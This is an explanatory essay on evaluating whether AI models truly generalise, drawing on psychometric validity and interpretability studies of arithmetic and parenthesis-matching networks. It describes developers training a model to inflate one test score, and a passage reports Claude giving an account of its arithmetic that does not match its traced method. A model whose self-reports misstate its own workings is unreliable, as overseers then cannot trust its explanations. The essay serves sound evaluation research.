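A precise forecast is stronger evidence than a vague one when it comes true. Suppose a model with a general capability has a 95% chance of scoring between 75% and 85% on a new exam, while a model with only a narrow pattern is equally likely to get any score from 0% to 100%. A score between 75% and 85% then multiplies the odds in favor of the general capability by 0.95 ÷ 0.10 = 9.5. If the forecast were only that the score would be above 50%, with the same 95% confidence, a correct forecast would multiply the odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.50 = 1.9.

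Successful predictions don't show a general capability when the new items share whatever the narrow pattern depends on. After Hans had given forty correct answers, anyone could have predicted that he would get the next forty right, as long as the questioner still knew the answers. Cronbach and Meehl give more weight to successful predictions about very different kinds of behavior, because another explanation is less likely to account for them all. By this standard, an AUC of 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks is stronger evidence than 0.84 on new items from familiar tasks.

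A model can be predictable and still narrow. An evaluator who knows that the refund agent approves every request can predict its score under any policy, because the score will equal the share of requests that deserve a refund. These accurate forecasts would confirm that the agent cannot judge refunds. Successful prediction is therefore very good evidence that a pattern is stable, but it is evidence of a general capability only if the forecast was based on the hypothesis that the model has that capability and a narrow pattern would probably have given a different result.

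Cronbach and Meehl give three possible explanations for a failed prediction: the test may not measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction may be wrong, or the experiment may have tested the prediction poorly. Researchers may revise the theory, but they must then test the new version on fresh data.

### Many models and one model

Correlations between tests are measured across a group of models, which may be alike for reasons other than a shared capability. Kearns controlled for the number of parameters but not for the amount or quality of the training data, which also affect most scores. Many open models are modified copies of the same original and inherit its strengths and any answers it memorized. In an earlier study of the same leaderboard, researchers reduced their sample from 3,862 models to 591, partly to remove redundant ones. Kearns kept nearly all the models, so the sample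 of 4,395 provides much less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated models would.

A high correlation across a population of models is also weak evidence about one model whose developer trained it for one test. In the example with four tests, suppose a developer trains an average model on problems like those in A until its score on A is 2 standard deviations above the average, while its scores on the other tests stay average. A's loading is still 0.9, because one model among thousands hardly changes it, but this model's score on A no longer reflects the capability.

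Psychologists face the same problem when pupils are coached for a test. Cronbach and Meehl explain that if the coaching also improves a pupil's work at school, the higher test score is a valid sign of better intellectual functioning. The test is a poor measure of that ability if only the score improves.

The other tests can expose this kind of training. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the developer's score on A is about 3 standard deviations from what its results on B, C and D predict, which is reason enough to investigate. But if the developer has trained the model on problems like those in all four tests, the scores will be consistent again, and the evaluator will need a test that the developer didn't prepare for.

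A profile based on demand ratings uses only the model's own results, so it doesn't depend on other models. It can still be too high if the developer trained the model on similar items. The unusualness scale helps only a little, because GPT-4o rates how likely an item is to have appeared in public sources, without information about what a particular developer used in training.

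## What the model's inner workings can show

Even a test no developer has prepared for covers only some of the inputs a model will receive, and two models that agree on every tested input can still differ on the rest. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small networks to accept or reject strings of parentheses. The training strings fitted two rules equally well. The first rule requires only equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, while the second also requires them to nest properly, as in (()).

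Every network got at least 99% right on new strings of the familiar kind. The researchers then tested them on strings such as ))((, on which the two rules disagree. Some networks accepted nearly all of these and others rejected nearly all. A few judged strings by their first symbol alone, although that rule would have failed on many familiar strings.

Someone who knew the rule inside each network could have predicted the difference, because the rule also determines the answers to untested strings. Mechanistic interpretability is the search for such rules in a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and in its activations, the numbers it computes for a particular input.

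### A network that memorizes first and computes later

The clearest example comes from modular addition, in which the count returns to 0 after the largest number, as on a clock. With the numbers 0 to 112, 100 + 50 gives 37, because 150 − 113 = 37. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the test. Its test accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed generalization "grokking".

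By studying the weights, Nanda and colleagues found that the finished network turns numbers into angles and adds the angles. A 12-hour clock shows how this works for 8 + 7 = 3:

1. Turn each number into an angle. At 30° per hour, 8 becomes 240° and 7 becomes 210°. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which are −0.5 and −0.87 for 8, and −0.87 and −0.5 for 7.
2. Combine the two angles using cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y. The results are 0 and 1, which correspond to 90°.
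3. Score each possible answer by the cosine of the difference between its angle and 90°. The number 3 is at 90° and scores 1, while 4 scores 0.87.
4. Repeat with a different step size and add the scores. At 150° per hour, 3 scores 1 again but 4 scores −0.87. The total is now 2 for the right answer, 0 for 4, and at most 1 for any other number.

The network used five step sizes. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the number next to it would score about −2.

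The researchers checked this explanation by deleting parts of the network's output. Performance fell to chance when they deleted the five step sizes, and improved slightly when they deleted everything else. They then made the same deletions at different points in training and measured the network's loss, which is lower when its predictions are better. *Restricted loss* is the loss when the network can use only the five step sizes, so it falls as the general method develops. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs when the network can't use those step sizes, so it stays low while the network relies on memory.

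| Passes through the data | Training pairs | Other pairs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Become correct | Mostly wrong | Falls | Stays high |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Correct | Mostly wrong | Rises | Starts to fall |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Correct | Become correct | Levels off | Keeps falling |

The network built its general method during thousands of passes in which its scores hardly moved. The test score jumped only when the network lost the memorized answers. It lost them because training penalized large weights, and the general method needed smaller weights than memorization did. At 9,000 passes, most of the general method was already in place, but a test would have suggested that the network had only memorized its training pairs.

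An evaluator of the finished network wouldn't need any of this, because they could easily test all 12,769 pairs. The measures also require knowing which step sizes the network ends up using, so the researchers could calculate them only after training. Other tasks need other measures. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that different measures work well for modular addition and modular multiplication. Even for addition, a network trained with different settings can learn a different method, according to earlier work described in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025).

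### How language models add

Language models appear to do ordinary arithmetic less neatly. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four models, chiefly Llama3-8B, complete problems such as 226 − 68. They replaced the activity of one part of the model with that part's activity on a different problem and measured how much the probability of the right answer changed. The parts that mattered formed a circuit, which still accounted for 96% of the model's performance when the researchers held everything outside it at its average activity.

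Most of the important neurons in the circuit (a neuron is a single unit of the network) followed simple rules. One neuron became active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and raised the probability of every number in that range. A program matched 91% of the important neurons to rules like this. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems that rule covered from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. The researchers concluded that the models used a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorized answers.

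Partial rules can together pick out an exact answer. For 226 − 68, a rule that the result is between 150 and 180 leaves 31 candidates. Adding a rule about the last digit would leave 158, 168 and 178, and adding a rule about the remainder after dividing by 3 would leave only 158.

According to IAIFI, an AI and physics research institute, a team at MIT found that language models use a tidier method, in which they represent numbers as points on a helix and add them by rotation. The two accounts may partly overlap, because a circle that repeats every ten numbers carries the same information as a rule about the last digit. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use such circular patterns but consider them only part of the mechanism.

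*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku combines rough and exact steps to add 36 and 59. The researchers built an approximate copy of the model from parts that are easier to interpret, traced how those parts affected each other, and checked the main results by changing activity in the real model. One path estimated that the sum was near 92, and another used the memorized fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together they gave 95. Only one in every ten numbers ends in 5, so the estimate has to be right only to within about five.

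When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it described the method taught in school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. This doesn't match the method they traced. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such guidance. A model's explanation is therefore weak evidence of the method it used. The text a model writes while solving a problem is also limited as evidence. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's activations contain more information about which steps matter for the answer than its written reasoning does.

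The tracing also showed that the model used one of its addition rules widely. The part that handled "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. In one citation, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960, which is 1959 plus 36. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this part with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Llama 3.1 8B reuses its arithmetic in a similar way, according to Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. To find the month six months after August, it turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts that to February.

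### Whether enough partial rules make a capability

One argument for counting a set of rules as a general capability is that if the rules give the right answer throughout a stated range, the model can do everything in that range. Ned Block's imagined lookup-table machine could hold an hour's conversation because its table has a reply to anything a person could say in that time. A neat method also isn't always broader than a set of rules. The modular-addition network works only on the numbers 0 to 112, so a complete table of 12,769 answers would work just as well.

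The counterargument is that failures are hard to foresee. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more of the model's rules applied to the problems it got wrong, the opposite of what the researchers had suspected, but those rules gave the correct answer slightly less total support. An evaluator with a complete list of the rules therefore still wouldn't know which problems to distrust.

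A fault in a single procedure is easier to find than a gap among thousands of rules. Adding two random digits requires a carry 45% of the time, so tests will soon expose a model that carries wrongly. A gap in the rules might affect one problem in 1,000, and 300 random tests would miss it 74% of the time (0.999^300 ≈ 0.74). The rules also give less reason than a single procedure to expect success outside the tested range. Carrying works for numbers of any length, but a neuron for results between 150 and 180 doesn't help with twenty-digit numbers.

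Coverage seems the better standard for judging whether a model has a capability within a range that evaluators have sampled well. It would be odd to deny that a model can add two-digit numbers if it gets every pair right. But to extend the claim to longer numbers, an evaluator needs to know whether the model's method would still work on them.

### Looking for signs of recall

Researchers can change an intermediate step in a model's computation to test whether the model recalled an answer or worked it out. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorized that sentence, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the model's internal representation of Texas with that of California, it answered "Sacramento". The intermediate step therefore affected the answer,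 although the researchers also found a more direct shortcut alongside it.

Tracing each answer takes a lot of work, so some researchers have looked for a general signal of recall. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, 200 mathematics problems and 200 factual questions, matched for length as closely as possible. A single weighted sum of the model's activations separated the two groups perfectly (AUC 1.00).

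This result is less impressive than it looks, because a program that saw only the words of the questions had an AUC of 0.99. The signal may largely reflect vocabulary. Even if it reflects something deeper, it identifies the kind of question, not how the model found its answer. A model can recall the answer to a mathematics problem, and Nabi does not equate factual questions with memorization.

The signal also changed with training. In a version of the model trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning, a newly fitted weighted sum still separated the groups perfectly, but its direction was about 63° from the original. An evaluator would have to refit the weighted sum for each version of a model.

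Other methods look for signs that a particular item was in the training data. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) says it is still unclear how those signs relate to the internal representations that researchers have linked to memorized behavior. Without that connection, a sign of exposure doesn't show that the model answered from memory.

### Forecasting failure on new inputs

An evaluator may only need to know whether the method that worked on familiar questions is still operating on a new one, not whether that method is recall or computation. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. In one task, the model had to say whether a price was between two limits, and earlier research had found where the model represents the comparisons it makes.

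For each new question, the method copies a specific part of the model's activity into its processing of questions it has already answered correctly. If the resulting answers match what the known mechanism implies, the method predicts that the model's answer to the new question is right. The table compares this method with the model's confidence, which is the probability it gave to its answer. The figures are AUCs for telling right answers from wrong ones after a change that shouldn't matter.

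| Task and change | Confidence | Known mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Price between two limits, new currency format | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Identifying a person in a sentence, names from another language | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Multiple-choice questions, distracting text added | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Following an instruction, longer input | 0.93 | 0.86 |

The method did best on 8 of the 10 tests. It helped most where researchers understood the mechanism well. It helped only a little on multiple-choice questions on subjects ranging from law to algebra, where they knew little beyond how the model picks an option. This limits its use, because evaluators rarely know the mechanism for the tasks that matter most to them.

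Forecasts have so far been weaker for harder mathematics. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to predict whether a model that has solved an olympiad problem would also solve altered versions of it. Entrants may use the model's weights and activations. The organizers tried two simple methods on an open model with eight billion parameters. The first used the activations at the end of the question and was right 58% of the time, while the second used signs of confidence during the model's reasoning and was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The results varied by about 7.5 and 10 points between subsets of the data, so the 58% is barely distinguishable from guessing. The Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* website lists a workshop on the competition for December 11, 2026.

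Li and colleagues could predict which rule each of the 270 parentheses networks would follow on unfamiliar strings by looking at its attention heads, the parts that move information between positions in the text. If a head tracked nesting on familiar strings, the network usually applied the nesting rule to unfamiliar ones. But when they removed these attention patterns, networks with one common type of head followed the nesting rule more often, which suggests that these heads had made the networks less likely to follow it, even though their presence predicted that they would.

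### Explanations tested on familiar inputs

The same experiment casts doubt on the common practice of confirming an explanation by deleting part of a network and seeing whether performance falls. In the parentheses networks, removing the attention patterns reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% but had large effects on unfamiliar ones, and the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). A part that seems unimportant on familiar inputs may therefore matter a lot on new ones, perhaps because other parts can replace it only in familiar cases.

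The arithmetic study is open to this objection. Nikankin and colleagues identified and evaluated their circuit on the same kind of problems, all of which the model had answered correctly, so the 96% measures how well the circuit explains correct answers to such problems. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) warns that checking an explanation only on the kind of data that produced it can create an illusion of understanding. Even explanations that hold up are partial. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases they captured only a small part of the mechanism. Anthropic said in 2025 that understanding the circuit for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort.

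More recent work hasn't removed these limits. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) notes that most successful explanations still come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, while an agent's inputs change with every action. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes detecting failures to generalize as a significant challenge for current methods.

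Evaluators can use even a partial explanation to decide what to test next. If Claude 3.5 Haiku combines a rough estimate with an exact last digit, a poor estimate should produce an answer that is off by ten, such as 85 or 105 for 36 + 59. Evaluators could check whether its mistakes on new sums follow this pattern. If most were off by one or two, the explanation would be wrong or incomplete for those sums.
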